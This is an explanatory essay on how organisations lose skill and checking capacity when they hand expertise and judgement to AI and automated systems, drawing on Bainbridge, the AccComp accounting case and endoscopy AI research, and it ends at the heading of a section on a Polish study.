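# When organisations hand expertise and judgement to AI systems: dependence, lost competence and independence

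## What it means for an organisation's judgement to move into an AI system

Externalised cognition is an organisation's reliance on a system outside its own staff for expertise, interpretation or judgement. The system may be software, such as an autopilot or a language model that drafts legal opinions, or a rating agency or firm of advisers. Organisations have long worked this way, but generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, has widened the range of mental work they can hand over. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 21% of American workers said in late 2025 that AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier.

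An employee who forgets how to do something can usually ask a colleague. Once all their colleagues use the same system, there may be nobody left to ask, and the organisation then depends on the system's supplier both for the work and for assurance that the work is good. How serious this is depends partly on which part of the work has moved into the system.

### Expertise, interpretation and judgement

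In an invented example, a maker of garden furniture buys steel tube under a three-year contract. The supplier writes to demand an 8% price rise and cites a clause that ties the price to the cost of raw steel. A purchasing officer has to reply.

Expertise is the general knowledge that any firm in the trade would need to write the reply, such as what these clauses normally allow, which steel index applies and how a tube maker's costs move with the price of steel. Interpretation is working out what is happening in this particular case. The officer knows that the index has risen by only 3%, that the last two deliveries came late and that the supplier recently lost a large customer, and she concludes that it is short of cash and is using the clause as a pretext. Judgement is choosing what to do about it, given what the firm wants and how much risk it can bear. She could refuse and perhaps lose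 the only supplier within a day's drive, or offer 4% in return for a guaranteed stock of tube.

An AI system can take over one of these layers without taking over the others. If the officer only asks it what the clause means, she can compare the answer with the contract or ring a lawyer. The system may also condense the letters, delivery records and accounts into half a page on the supplier's position. She still decides, but on facts she did not select, and if the summary omits the late deliveries, she will not find out unless she opens the records herself. The system may then draft the reply, including the 4% offer, for her to approve. She signs it, but the software has weighed a nearby supplier against a cheaper distant one, perhaps using priorities that nobody at the firm ever wrote down.

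Staff need different resources to check an AI system's factual statements, its readings of a situation and its judgements. They can check a statement about contract clauses against the contract. To check a reading of the situation, someone has to have read the same material. A judgement has no correct answer to compare it with, and people can contest it only if they have reasons of their own. An organisation that can do this has independence of judgement, meaning it can reach, defend and act on a conclusion that differs from the system's or its supplier's.

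### Where the idea comes from

Well before language models existed, cognitive scientists described thinking that spreads across people and equipment. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* draws on more than 100 flights that Hutchins observed from airline cockpits. Before landing, a jet slows down in stages, and at each stage the crew must extend the flaps and slats, movable surfaces that enlarge the wing, before the speed drops below a safe minimum. The minimum depends on the aircraft's weight. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a pilot reads the weight off a gauge about half an hour before landing, opens a booklet of printed cards at the matching page and posts it where both pilots can see it. The pilots then slide small markers, called speed bugs, round the rims of their airspeed dials to match the speeds on the card. For the rest of the approach they compare a needle with a marker, so they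 don't need to recall a number. Hutchins concluded that the cockpit as a whole, people and instruments together, does the remembering, and that the markers do not improve the pilots' own memory.

On this view, a purchasing office that relies on software has not necessarily lost any ability, since the ability may now belong to a larger system that works better than the officer did alone. But the office may lack the cockpit's redundancy, which Hutchins found surprising. The crew compares the same speeds as they appear on the card, on both dials, in the pilots' spoken calls and, to some extent, in their memories. Where a single model supplies both the summary and the recommendation, the office has no comparable way to cross-check them.

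In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that outside objects can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. The notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so Clark and Chalmers hold that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. They allowed that a person's secretary or accountant might hold some of that person's beliefs in the same way. They also argued that the person depends on the external part, and that removing it lowers competence just as removing part of the brain would.

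Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it constantly, reaches it easily and accepts what it contains without question. An office AI system can meet the first two conditions, but Margondai and colleagues point out that automatic acceptance is a difficulty. Otto does not check his notebook, but a careful user ought to check a language model's output. Clark and Chalmers also suggested, less confidently, that Otto must have accepted each entry before he wrote it down. A system's verdict on the steel supplier does not meet that condition, because nobody at the firm held that view before the system produced it.

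A firm needs knowledge of its own to consult an outside source carefully. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it depends largely on the related knowledge it already has. Firms gain much of this knowledge as a by-product of doing the work themselves. They cited research in which firms that ran their own research and development made better use of findings from elsewhere, and other work that traced a similar benefit to running a factory. One well-informed specialist may not be enough, because colleagues need some background to understand what the specialist tells them. Learning also builds on earlier learning, so a firm that neglects a field early may find it hard to enter later.

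They wrote about innovation, so applying their argument to advice from AI systems is an extension, though a natural one. The purchasing officer can tell a good analysis of a price clause from a bad one because she has spent years arguing over such clauses. If software takes over that work, the firm stops producing this knowledge without having decided to.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The same problem arose in industrial plants decades earlier. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants with some examples from the flight deck, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can worsen the problems with human operators that it was meant to remove. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators also have to watch the machinery and take over when it fails.

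Taking over from an automatic system is the hardest part of an operator's job, because something has usually gone wrong by then and the operator must take unusual actions that need more skill than routine running. But operators used to practise through routine running, which the system now does. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. The fine timing this takes fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become inexperienced again.

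Bainbridge applied the same reasoning to knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching alone cannot replace that experience. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Under manual control, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has just been called by an alarm does not have time to do this.

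Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Making them write a log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that people cannot verify a computer's decisions as they happen, because companies install computers to decide faster and on more information than a person can. The monitor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since the monitor has no standard to apply if the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough.

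She also warned that former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, using skills that later operators could not be expected to have. Good results in a system's early years are therefore weak evidence about later ones. The most reliable systems may also need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice from real events. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, a simulator, but conceded that no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen.

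The argument in Bainbridge's paper rests on laboratory studies and industrial experience, not on measurements of any plant before and after automation. An office has no process that fluctuates around a target, so the paper's points about knowledge and monitoring apply there more easily than its points about manual control. Bainbridge also considered computers that give advice, and what she found closely fits present-day assistants. She observed that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and that following advice gives them no practice in thinking.

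### What people can do with the system switched off

Assisted performance is how well people do a task with the AI system, and unaided performance is how well the same people do it without. According to Margondai and colleagues, research finds that offloading, the habit of handing mental work to a tool, improves assisted performance but reduces people's unaided memory and skill for whatever they handed over. In ordinary operation an organisation sees only assisted performance. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls it masking when managers therefore take a steady flow of AI output as proof that the organisation still has the ability behind it. Rohde's argument is conceptual and offers no new data, but the mistake is easy to make when nobody measures unaided performance.

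Low unaided performance can result from skill erosion or missed skill formation. Skill erosion is a decline among people who once had the skill, such as a purchasing officer who negotiated for twenty years and has since spent five approving drafts. Missed skill formation means that people never acquire the skill because the system did the work that would have taught them, as with a trainee who joined after the software was introduced. Practice may restore the officer's skill, but the trainee needs a teacher, and the firm may not have one once the officer retires.

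People with intact skills can still fail to use them. Automation complacency means that people stop monitoring a system because it has rarely failed. After a year of accurate summaries, for example, the officer no longer opens the delivery records. Automation bias means that people follow a system's output despite other evidence they have. The officer has a note about the late deliveries on her desk but accepts the summary's statement that the supplier is punctual. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguished the two by the first failure after a run of correct operation, associating wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency.

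More training does not seem to be enough to prevent complacency and bias. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experimental literature in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found both tendencies in experts as well as novices when people handle several tasks at once, and concluded that simple practice does not remove them. Evidence on generative AI is thinner. A survey of 319 knowledge workers, included in a review by Margondai and colleagues, linked higher confidence in the AI to less critical thinking about its output, by the workers' own account.

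In June 2026 BCG, the management consultancy, surveyed 70 senior executives. Half said they already saw de-skilling in their organisations, and more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. Almost 90% cited people relying on AI output without challenging it, and 53% cited slower development of junior staff. Only one company in ten had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives to address de-skilling, and a third had never explicitly discussed it.

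These answers are a small group's opinions about other people's skills. BCG reports no test of anyone's work without AI, and it has a commercial interest in the subject, since it advises companies on reorganising work around AI and follows its figures with six strategies for leaders. The survey is good evidence that executives are worried and that few have acted, but it cannot show how much skill has been lost. According to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?*, BCG's head of people and organisation, David Martin, recommends a week without AI every quarter, to prove that one can still do the job as well. A company that recorded the results would have a rough measure of unaided performance, which the survey lacks.

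### Errors that get through

For an organisation that puts its name to the work, what counts is the number of mistakes that nobody stops. Checking capacity is the share of a system's errors that the organisation can find with its own people and methods. The errors that get through are then:

system error rate × (1 − checking capacity)

In an invented example, a system makes errors in 5% of cases and staff catch 80% of them, which leaves uncaught errors in 5% × 0.2 = 1% of cases. The organisation then replaces it with a better system that errs in only 2% of cases. By now the staff have less practice and less reason to look closely, and they catch only 30% of the errors, which leaves 2% × 0.7 = 1.4%. The organisation's results are worse even though the new system makes fewer than half as many errors. To stay at 1%, the staff would have had to catch half of the new system's errors.

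In 1,000 cases, the staff found 40 of the old system's 50 errors but find only 6 of the new system's 20, so the number they miss has risen from 10 to 14. A manager who counts only the errors found sees a fall from 40 to 6 and will probably conclude that checking has become a waste of money. To get the formula's figure for checking capacity, the organisation has to know about errors that the usual checks miss, for instance by planting some or having a separate team redo a sample of cases from scratch.

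People's ability to catch errors need not fall when a system improves. If they had still caught 80% of errors, the better system's errors would have got through in only 0.4% of cases. But people catch fewer errors when they become complacent or lose practice, and the errors may also become harder to spot. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. With language models, a wrong paragraph usually looks much like a correct one.

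If an officer checks a model's answer by asking the same model for a second opinion, both answers may contain the same mistake. This is correlated error, in which several people, checks or organisations make the same mistake because they rely on one source.

### When losing a skill does no harm

There is a reasonable argument that handing judgement to AI systems is nothing new. Organisations have always bought expertise, and a furniture maker that trained its own patent lawyers would make worse furniture. Cohen and Levinthal, whose theory favours keeping knowledge in the firm, cited research suggesting that most innovations come from borrowing rather than invention. Many lost skills were also obsolete, such as using a slide rule, which purchasing staff no longer need to process orders.

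Earlier tools have often left people more capable, too. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pooled 79 and 54 classroom studies and found that pupils who used calculators became better at calculation and problem-solving. Another meta-analysis, of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Few people now think that literacy made humanity duller, though Plato feared that writing would weaken memory. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, accept that in the past people who gained such tools mostly reorganised and specialised their mental work.

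This is strong evidence against any general claim that tools make people less able, but it applies less directly to organisations. An office that installs an AI system usually has nobody whose job is to make sure that staff learn, as a teacher makes sure that pupils learn mathematics. The finding on older adults is an association, and people in better mental health may be more likely to take up technology. The results are also mixed, as Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation showed a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years.

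Generative AI might break the pattern because people can hand their reasoning over to it. A calculator only performs a step, whereas a language model can explain, weigh alternatives and recommend. Gutoreva and colleagues regard this as a difference in kind. Margondai and colleagues regard it as a hypothesis with early and limited support, which is more defensible on the evidence so far.

An organisation can decide which skills to keep before that dispute is settled. It needs to ask whether it is still responsible for the task and must act when the system fails. Skill with a slide rule fails this test, because a broken calculator is a minor nuisance and can be replaced. Bainbridge similarly distinguished plants that are simple and cheap to shut down, which can do so automatically without anyone needing the skill to rescue them, from aircraft in the air, which have to be kept flying.

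Under the first half of the test, an organisation that answers for a task needs enough checking capacity to know what it is signing. Under the second, an organisation that must also act when the system fails needs an exit plan, a tested way to continue the task after losing a system or supplier. The plan may rely on staff doing the task unaided or on a second supplier that does not share the first one's faults. The furniture maker needs both checking capacity and an exit plan, because its directors answer for the steel contract and must reply by the deadline even if the software fails. An accounting firm that can no longer do one of its own tasks is in the same position with its clients, and so are airline pilots whose automation disconnects in flight.

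## An accounting firm that forgot how to do its own task

AccComp is a pseudonym for an accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about €130 million. For seven years the firm used specialised software that did one difficult accounting task almost without error. When managers retired the software in 2015, the accountants could no longer do the task themselves. For *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed staff who were still dealing with the consequences, to try to explain how the skill had been lost.

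The software followed fixed rules, and Rinta-Kahila (2024) states in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that it used no machine learning or AI. The accountants still relied on it for knowledge of tax law and for the accuracy of reports they were legally responsible for.

### The task and the software

The task was fixed asset management, which means tracking the buildings, machines and vehicles a company owns and calculating their depreciation, the share of their cost assigned to each year of use. AccComp did this work for other companies, including energy companies with large and complicated holdings.

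*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, places it in Finland, where a company may depreciate an asset at one rate in its accounts and at another for tax. The accountant has to record the difference, called the depreciation differential, so that the two sets of figures agree.

In an invented example, a client buys a machine for €100,000. In its accounts, it writes off €10,000 a year for ten years. For tax, it deducts 20% of the remaining value each year.

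| Year | Written off in the accounts | Deducted for tax | Differential for the year | Accumulated differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10,000 | €20,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| 2 | €10,000 | €16,000 | €6,000 | €16,000 |
| 3 | €10,000 | €12,800 | €2,800 | €18,800 |
| 4 | €10,000 | €10,240 | €240 | €19,040 |
| 5 | €10,000 | €8,192 | −€1,808 | €17,232 |

After two years the machine is worth €80,000 in the accounts and €64,000 for tax. The €16,000 difference is the accumulated differential, and if nobody has entered it, the figures do not match. From the fifth year the differential shrinks, because the tax deduction has fallen below the write-off in the accounts. In a company with thousands of assets bought in different years, some differentials are growing while others are shrinking, so an accountant who finds a mismatch years later may have to go back through the assets one by one.

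Finnish companies can also write off an amount in their accounts and leave it "on the shelf" to claim for tax later, which requires an extra tax form. The law and the tax office's guidance were of little practical help with any of this, so accountants learned mostly by doing.

Until 2008 AccComp used a customised module of its general business software, which did not meet the national requirements, and its accountants did much of the work by hand. That year the firm bought a new accounting system and added a specialised program, which the 2023 study calls FAMSyst. (The 2018 paper dates the program's use from 2005. The later paper draws on more interviews, and its dates are the ones used here.)

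An accountant entered the purchase price and chose a depreciation method. FAMSyst then calculated the depreciation for both purposes, allocated the differentials and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. It also supplied answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask. Its supplier, FAMComp, updated it whenever the law changed.

The program removed errors that had often led to questions from the tax office, and correspondence with officials dropped to a minimum. Accountants had more time for other clients and liked their work better. According to Rinta-Kahila, the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial after the trouble that followed, and thought his team had been caught off guard because they had become complacent.

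### What happened when the software went

In 2015 upper management decided to move all accounting functions to one central system to make the firm's IT more uniform. The new system had no features specific to fixed assets. The managers did not fully know how much of the fixed-asset accounting FAMSyst did, or how far the accountants had come to depend on it.

The accountants told the project team which features they wanted, but they could not ask for functions they had never noticed. In the 2018 paper by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, one accountant recalled that the planners had left out something they regarded as a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the differentials.

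After the changeover, the accountants had to calculate depreciation in Excel. AccComp had appointed one of them as FAMSyst's key user, to keep colleagues' knowledge of the rules up to date. This person was unhappy about the decision and soon left the firm, taking much of its remaining expertise in the subject.

Clients and the tax agency then began to ask why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the differentials. An accountant whom the researchers call Amy said the staff had not known that FAMSyst did this, or that somebody had to do it. Reports of the timing differ. According to the 2023 paper, the questions came some months after the changeover, but one accountant remembered noticing only after a year, and the 2018 paper gives the gap in the entries as two years.

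One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures at all. The firm could not correct them on its own, so it hired consultants from FAMComp, who traced the missing entries with an Excel model and produced correct tax reports. Another accountant, Donna, said AccComp would otherwise have faced sanctions.

AccComp therefore had to buy expertise from the supplier whose product it had just dropped. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conclude that lost skill gives a supplier more bargaining power and leaves the customer with less control over its own operations. AccComp was lucky that its supplier employed people who understood both the program and Finnish depreciation. AccComp had no exit plan, and nobody had tried doing the work without FAMSyst before the firm switched it off.

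### How strong the evidence is

The researchers came across the lost skills while studying automation and professional identity. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 people at AccComp, and three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do fixed-asset work without the software. The team then interviewed two managers at FAMComp and a director of the national association of accounting firms, and spoke to AccComp's staff again in 2017 and 2020. In all, they held 25 interviews with 16 people, totalling almost 25 hours.

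Such cases are hard to find, because firms seldom admit to outsiders that their staff have become less competent. But the study covers only one firm, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. They were also recalling changes that had begun up to eight years before the first interview. Nobody tested the accountants' skill before, during or after the FAMSyst years, so the study cannot measure how much skill they lost, which researchers have tried to do for endoscopists. The authors also say they cannot tell when the skill faded.

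In 2017 the interviewers tried to avoid leading interviewees by not using the term "skill erosion" until the interviewee did. The team was less careful with its questions for the 2020 round, one of which asked why FAMSyst had reduced the accountants' ability to handle complex cases.

The missing entries are better evidence than people's memories of their own ability, because clients and officials found them independently of the researchers. A badly planned changeover explains part of the failure, and a team with all its old skill might also have overlooked a function that ran in the background. But such a team could have corrected the figures once it knew about the gap, whereas AccComp needed the supplier to do it.

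The study uses "skill erosion", the term in its title, broadly enough to include knowledge that never develops. Sue had long experience of fixed-asset work, lost much of what she knew, and had to relearn the task after 2015. Amy had not done the work before FAMSyst, and the 2018 paper reports that she lacked the manual skills to begin with, which makes hers a case of missed skill formation. She had to learn much of the task for the first time after 2015. Both were by then established members of staff.

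### Three things the accountants stopped doing

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues divide careful work on a task into three activities, and found that the accountants had let go of each of them.

The accountants did not follow what the software did. Before 2008 they worked through the steps themselves, so they knew where every figure came from. With FAMSyst they entered data and received a report. Sue said that one could trust the program without always understanding it. Carol, who ran the unit and knew the subject well, later asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

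The accountants also stopped keeping up their knowledge. Tax rules on fixed assets change often, and FAMComp built each change into the program. Amy recalled tuning out during internal training because the program already handled whatever the trainer was explaining. Mary, another accountant, said that when the software understands everything, the user doesn't need to know much.

Finally, the accountants stopped assessing FAMSyst's reports before sending them to the tax agency. When the agency asked about an unclear item, Mary copied the program's suggested answer into her reply. The accountants' checking capacity, as described in the previous section, had fallen towards zero. This had no visible effect because the program made almost no errors.

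Losing any one of these makes the others harder to keep up. An accountant who does not know the current rules has nothing to compare a report with, and one who has never followed the steps will not know which figures are most likely to be wrong. The division also gives managers signs to look for, because it is easier to see whether people attend training or query reports than to measure their skill.

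### The four loops

The researchers drew a diagram of causes that feed back on one another to explain how these habits lapsed. They based it on "shifting the burden", a pattern from the work of the management theorist Peter Senge. In this pattern, a problem has a slow, lasting remedy and a quick one that relieves the symptom. The quick remedy draws attention away from the slow one and gradually makes it less workable. For example, a tired person who drinks more coffee may put off sleeping properly and come to need still more coffee. At AccComp, the problem was the burden of fixed-asset work.

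In the mindfulness loop, a difficult task makes accountants pay attention to the steps, the rules and the results. This attention makes them more skilled, which makes the task less of a burden, but only after a delay because learning takes time.

In the reliance loop, accountants respond to the burden by handing the task to software, which reduces the burden at once. Both loops limit the original problem, and they can operate together. Senge accepted quick remedies as long as people combined them with the lasting one. An accountant could in principle let FAMSyst do the arithmetic and still study how it reached the result.

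The individual erosion loop is a side effect of reliance. As the software keeps producing good results, accountants become complacent and pay less attention. They forget what they knew or don't learn what is new, and the task becomes harder for them to do or understand. This gives them more reason to rely on the software.

In the organisational erosion loop, reliance on software frees staff for other tasks, so the firm performs better. Managers see the improvement and no harm, so they do less to make staff maintain their skills. AccComp encouraged its accountants to attend outside training but required it only of the key user, and it never assessed anyone's knowledge of fixed assets. Without pressure from management, the accountants paid even less attention to the task.

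The authors also describe influences from outside the loops. Changing laws and clients with complicated assets increase the burden, which strengthens the case for both learning and software. Professional standards can push a firm to maintain skills even when its managers see no need. This pressure was too weak at AccComp, but the authors expect it to be stronger in places such as hospitals.

The diagram has no equations, and nobody has estimated the strength or speed of its links, so a manager can't use it to work out how much practice would have been enough. One link is also hard to observe while the software works. The individual loop depends on the task becoming more burdensome as skill declines, but for seven years the accountants felt less burden because FAMSyst did the work. The extra burden appeared only after 2015, when they pleaded with managers to build automatic fixed-asset functions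 into the new system. The managers refused at first because they thought the accountants themselves should have the ability.

The researchers also showed the model to two people at each of two other accounting companies. All four recognised the problem and found the model useful. This suggests that the model makes sense to practitioners, but four favourable opinions cannot establish that the causes in it are correct.

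### Why reliability made the loss worse

FAMSyst did not make the regular mistakes that would have forced the accountants to check its reports and so keep some of their skill. Penttinen, one of the study's authors, told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*, that the system was in a way "too perfect". *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes the same tendency in automated business processes more generally, where people become less aware as the technology becomes more robust.

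FAMSyst's reliability also removed the signals that might have warned the firm. Auditors and the tax office did not complain about the reports, and the accountants took this as confirmation that all was well. But the lack of complaints was evidence only about FAMSyst's competence, because there would have been none whether or not the accountants understood the reports.

The researchers call this kind of loss latent. The accountants had little reason to suspect it, because they could still complete the task and the knowledge they had lost seemed to be available in the program whenever they needed it. Managers saw lower costs and satisfied clients. John, the team leader, knew the subject well and had managed the introduction of FAMSyst, but he said that nobody recognised the risk at the time. Carol's expertise did not help either, because she discovered the accountants' lack of knowledge only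 when she questioned them after the changeover.

Complacency may be only part of the explanation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an organisation that knows its staff will lose skill and decides how much practice to pay for. The better its automated checker works, the fewer additional errors a skilled person catches, so the organisation has less reason to keep people skilled. In the paper's illustration, with the least informative checker, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors in normal operation and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With the most informative checker, it detects 99.3% in normal operation but only 21.5% at the first failure, because it has stopped paying for routine practice.

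These percentages come from Gan and Gan's assumptions and do not describe a real firm, but they show that an organisation can reach AccComp's position through a deliberate calculation. AccComp's managers made no such calculation, because they did not know what they were giving up. If they had known, they might still have decided that seven years of savings were worth a difficult recovery. Neither paper on the firm estimates the savings or the cost of the disruption, so nobody can say whether AccComp lost money overall. However, its accountants were legally responsible for reports they could not check, and that would have been true even if FAMSyst had never been withdrawn.

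### Why the safeguards failed

AccComp had bought software with good explanations. An accountant could press the F1 key to see the logic behind an operation, or extract an Excel sheet that showed how FAMSyst had calculated a value. The software came with a clear manual, and FAMComp ran training courses. The accountants rarely used the explanation function because they saw little practical value in it. John said later that they should have used it more.

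The explanations may even have increased reliance. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that staff felt reassured knowing they could look up the reasoning if they needed it. An explanation helps people keep a skill only if they work through it, and nobody at AccComp had to. More detailed explanations would not necessarily solve this. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews evidence that explanations that take a lot of mental effort can increase automation bias, though actively verifying results can reduce complacency.

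The firm relied on one person, the key user, to learn the rules and pass them on. This was also a weak safeguard, because colleagues who no longer did the work had little use for what they heard. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that colleagues need some background to learn from a specialist. The arrangement let managers believe the firm had kept its expertise, when one employee held most of it.

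That employee's role was also tied to FAMSyst. The decision to retire the program created the need for manual expertise and led the person who had most of it to resign. A safeguard offers little protection if the decision to remove the system can remove the safeguard too. A second expert might have helped, particularly one who regularly prepared some reports by hand and wasn't attached to the software.

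### How the firm rebuilt the skill

The accountants could still open old client records in an offline version of FAMSyst, so they started by comparing its figures with their own. They also copied its tax forms into Excel and worked backwards to find the rules that had produced the numbers. This solved some of the simpler cases. For the rest, they read the manual, the law and the professional literature, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the tax rules.

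They worked on problems together and wrote manuals for different kinds of case, which later staff could use. Managers arranged workshops built around example cases, sent accountants to courses run by the chamber of commerce, and now made attendance mandatory. The firm still bought advice from FAMComp for the hardest cases.

By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to retire FAMSyst, the accountants' skill showed what the 2023 paper calls a clear upward trend, though the paper did not find that they had recovered completely. Mary said that as their skills improved, the process became clearer and they no longer had to check the instructions all the time. That fits the mindfulness loop, in which skill eventually makes the task easier, but the evidence is again what the staff said.

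The recovery was hard on the people involved. Sue had done mainly ordinary accounting and some fixed-asset work. After the changeover, fixed assets took up most of her time, which she disliked. John called the period excruciating. The accounting manager still saw some benefit in going back to manual work, because staff who understood the accounting could notice when a program made a calculation error. But he also thought the firm would have to automate more, because manual fixed-asset work took up almost the whole profit margin on outsourced accounting.

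AccComp did go back to some automation, trying to add functions to the new system for the more repetitive steps while expecting accountants to understand the whole task. Carol also changed the role of team leaders, who had previously told others what was right. She wanted the knowledge spread through the team, with leaders as the last resort. The study does not follow these changes long enough to show whether they prevent another loss of competence.

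Training that starts after a failure also takes time to work, and until then the firm has to manage with whatever skill remains. In Gan and Gan's example, new training takes four periods to have an effect and staff lose 10% of their skill in each period. To keep skill from falling below a required level of 1, the organisation has to begin with 1.372, which is 1 divided by 0.9 three times. AccComp began below the level it needed, so it had to buy help in the meantime. Gan and Gan point to another temporary measure, accepting more false alarms. In their illustration, the organisation with the best checker raises its detection at the first failure from 21.5% to 50.6% by letting its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%. For an accounting firm, this would mean sending many more correct reports for a second look until its staff had learned to tell them from incorrect ones.

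### What carries over to generative AI

The reliance loop should apply to generative AI with little change, because generative AI relieves people of tedious work immediately, and on many more tasks than a program for fixed assets could. The mindfulness loop should also apply wherever people learn by doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and warns that users may never acquire the knowledge they need to take over from the agents. In accounting, Jędrzejka's *The AI paradox* argues on theoretical grounds that automating foundational tasks disrupts how people become experts.

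Direct evidence that generative AI erodes skill is more limited. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people performed better with generative AI, but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once they lost access to it. The paper also notes that surveys linking heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking do not show that anyone's skill has declined.

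It is less certain that language models would lead to the same complacency. AccComp's accountants stopped checking software that was almost always right, whereas language models err more often and in ways that are harder to anticipate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. Their measures included whether an agent gave consistent results when it repeated a task and whether its stated confidence matched its success. Across two years of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Newer models may do better, but an agent that succeeds at a task once and fails at it the next time gives its users more reason to keep checking than FAMSyst did.

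Frequent errors might protect skills by giving staff a reason to stay alert, but only if staff check the system's work. A user who has stopped checking sees few errors and may think an unreliable system is reliable. This complacency is also more dangerous than it was at AccComp, where almost all the unchecked reports were correct. When a system errs more often, the damage begins while it is still in use, which may at least reveal the loss of skill sooner.

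Some firms may avoid AccComp's position by handing over different tasks. *Generative AI and Professional Judgement*, by Chai, Nicholson and colleagues, reports preliminary findings from a mid-sized British accounting practice that uses generative AI mainly for structured, less risky work and leaves complex, risky tasks largely to people. AccComp instead automated a task that accountants found especially difficult. It is unclear whether the British practice will keep to this division as the systems improve.

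FAMSyst could also show the calculation behind a figure, whereas complex AI models are often opaque. Opacity can discourage reliance, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which experts overrode AI advice because it came without reasons. But it would also make recovery harder once people relied on a system. AccComp's staff could reconstruct FAMSyst's rules from its old reports because the program applied the same rules every time. A language model's old answers offer no comparable set of rules to recover. The supplier of a general-purpose model is also less likely than FAMComp to have experts in Finnish depreciation whom a customer can hire.

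AccComp's own managers chose to retire FAMSyst, but an event outside the firm may also expose the loss. Ruissalo, who co-wrote the study, described to Athow how a firm might reuse a prompt that has worked for a long time until the supplier replaces the underlying model and the results change. Staff who had stopped examining the output might not notice the change.

Penttinen and Ruissalo recommend workshops on unusual cases, training environments without automation, and regular checks that require employees to justify an output. They also want firms to consider how likely a system is to become unavailable and which skills they would then need. These measures address the habits that lapsed at AccComp, but the two researchers do not report testing them.

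## Endoscopists before and after AI: is the loss of skill real?

Nobody tested AccComp's accountants without their software until it was gone, so nobody knows how much skill they lost. Endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera on a flexible tube, are easier to study because many clinics already record how often they find a growth, and a clinic can work for a day without its AI. A Polish team that used such records found that unaided performance fell markedly after AI was introduced, but a Norwegian team, which shares one member with the Polish team, found no significant change after AI was removed.

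### Polyp detection and how clinics score it

In a colonoscopy, the doctor guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back. The doctor looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, a type that can turn into cancer. Removing an adenoma prevents this, but doctors miss many of them. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 15,000 tandem colonoscopies, in which a patient has two examinations in a row. The analysis found that doctors missed 26% of adenomas.

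Computer-aided detection software analyses the camera's live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it.

The usual measure of this work is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. European and American professional societies set a minimum of 25% for screening. According to Spadaccini and colleagues, 44 randomised trials together showed a rate of 36.7% without AI and 44.7% with it. They also describe a study of 136 doctors whose rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%, in which each extra percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk of later cancer.

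The rate is useful for comparing assisted and unaided performance because clinics can calculate it the same way with the AI on or off. A pathologist confirms each adenoma, so the rate does not depend on the doctor's opinion of their own work. However, it varies with the patients, since older people and men have more adenomas. It is also coarse, because finding one of a patient's four adenomas counts the same as finding all four.

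### The Polish study

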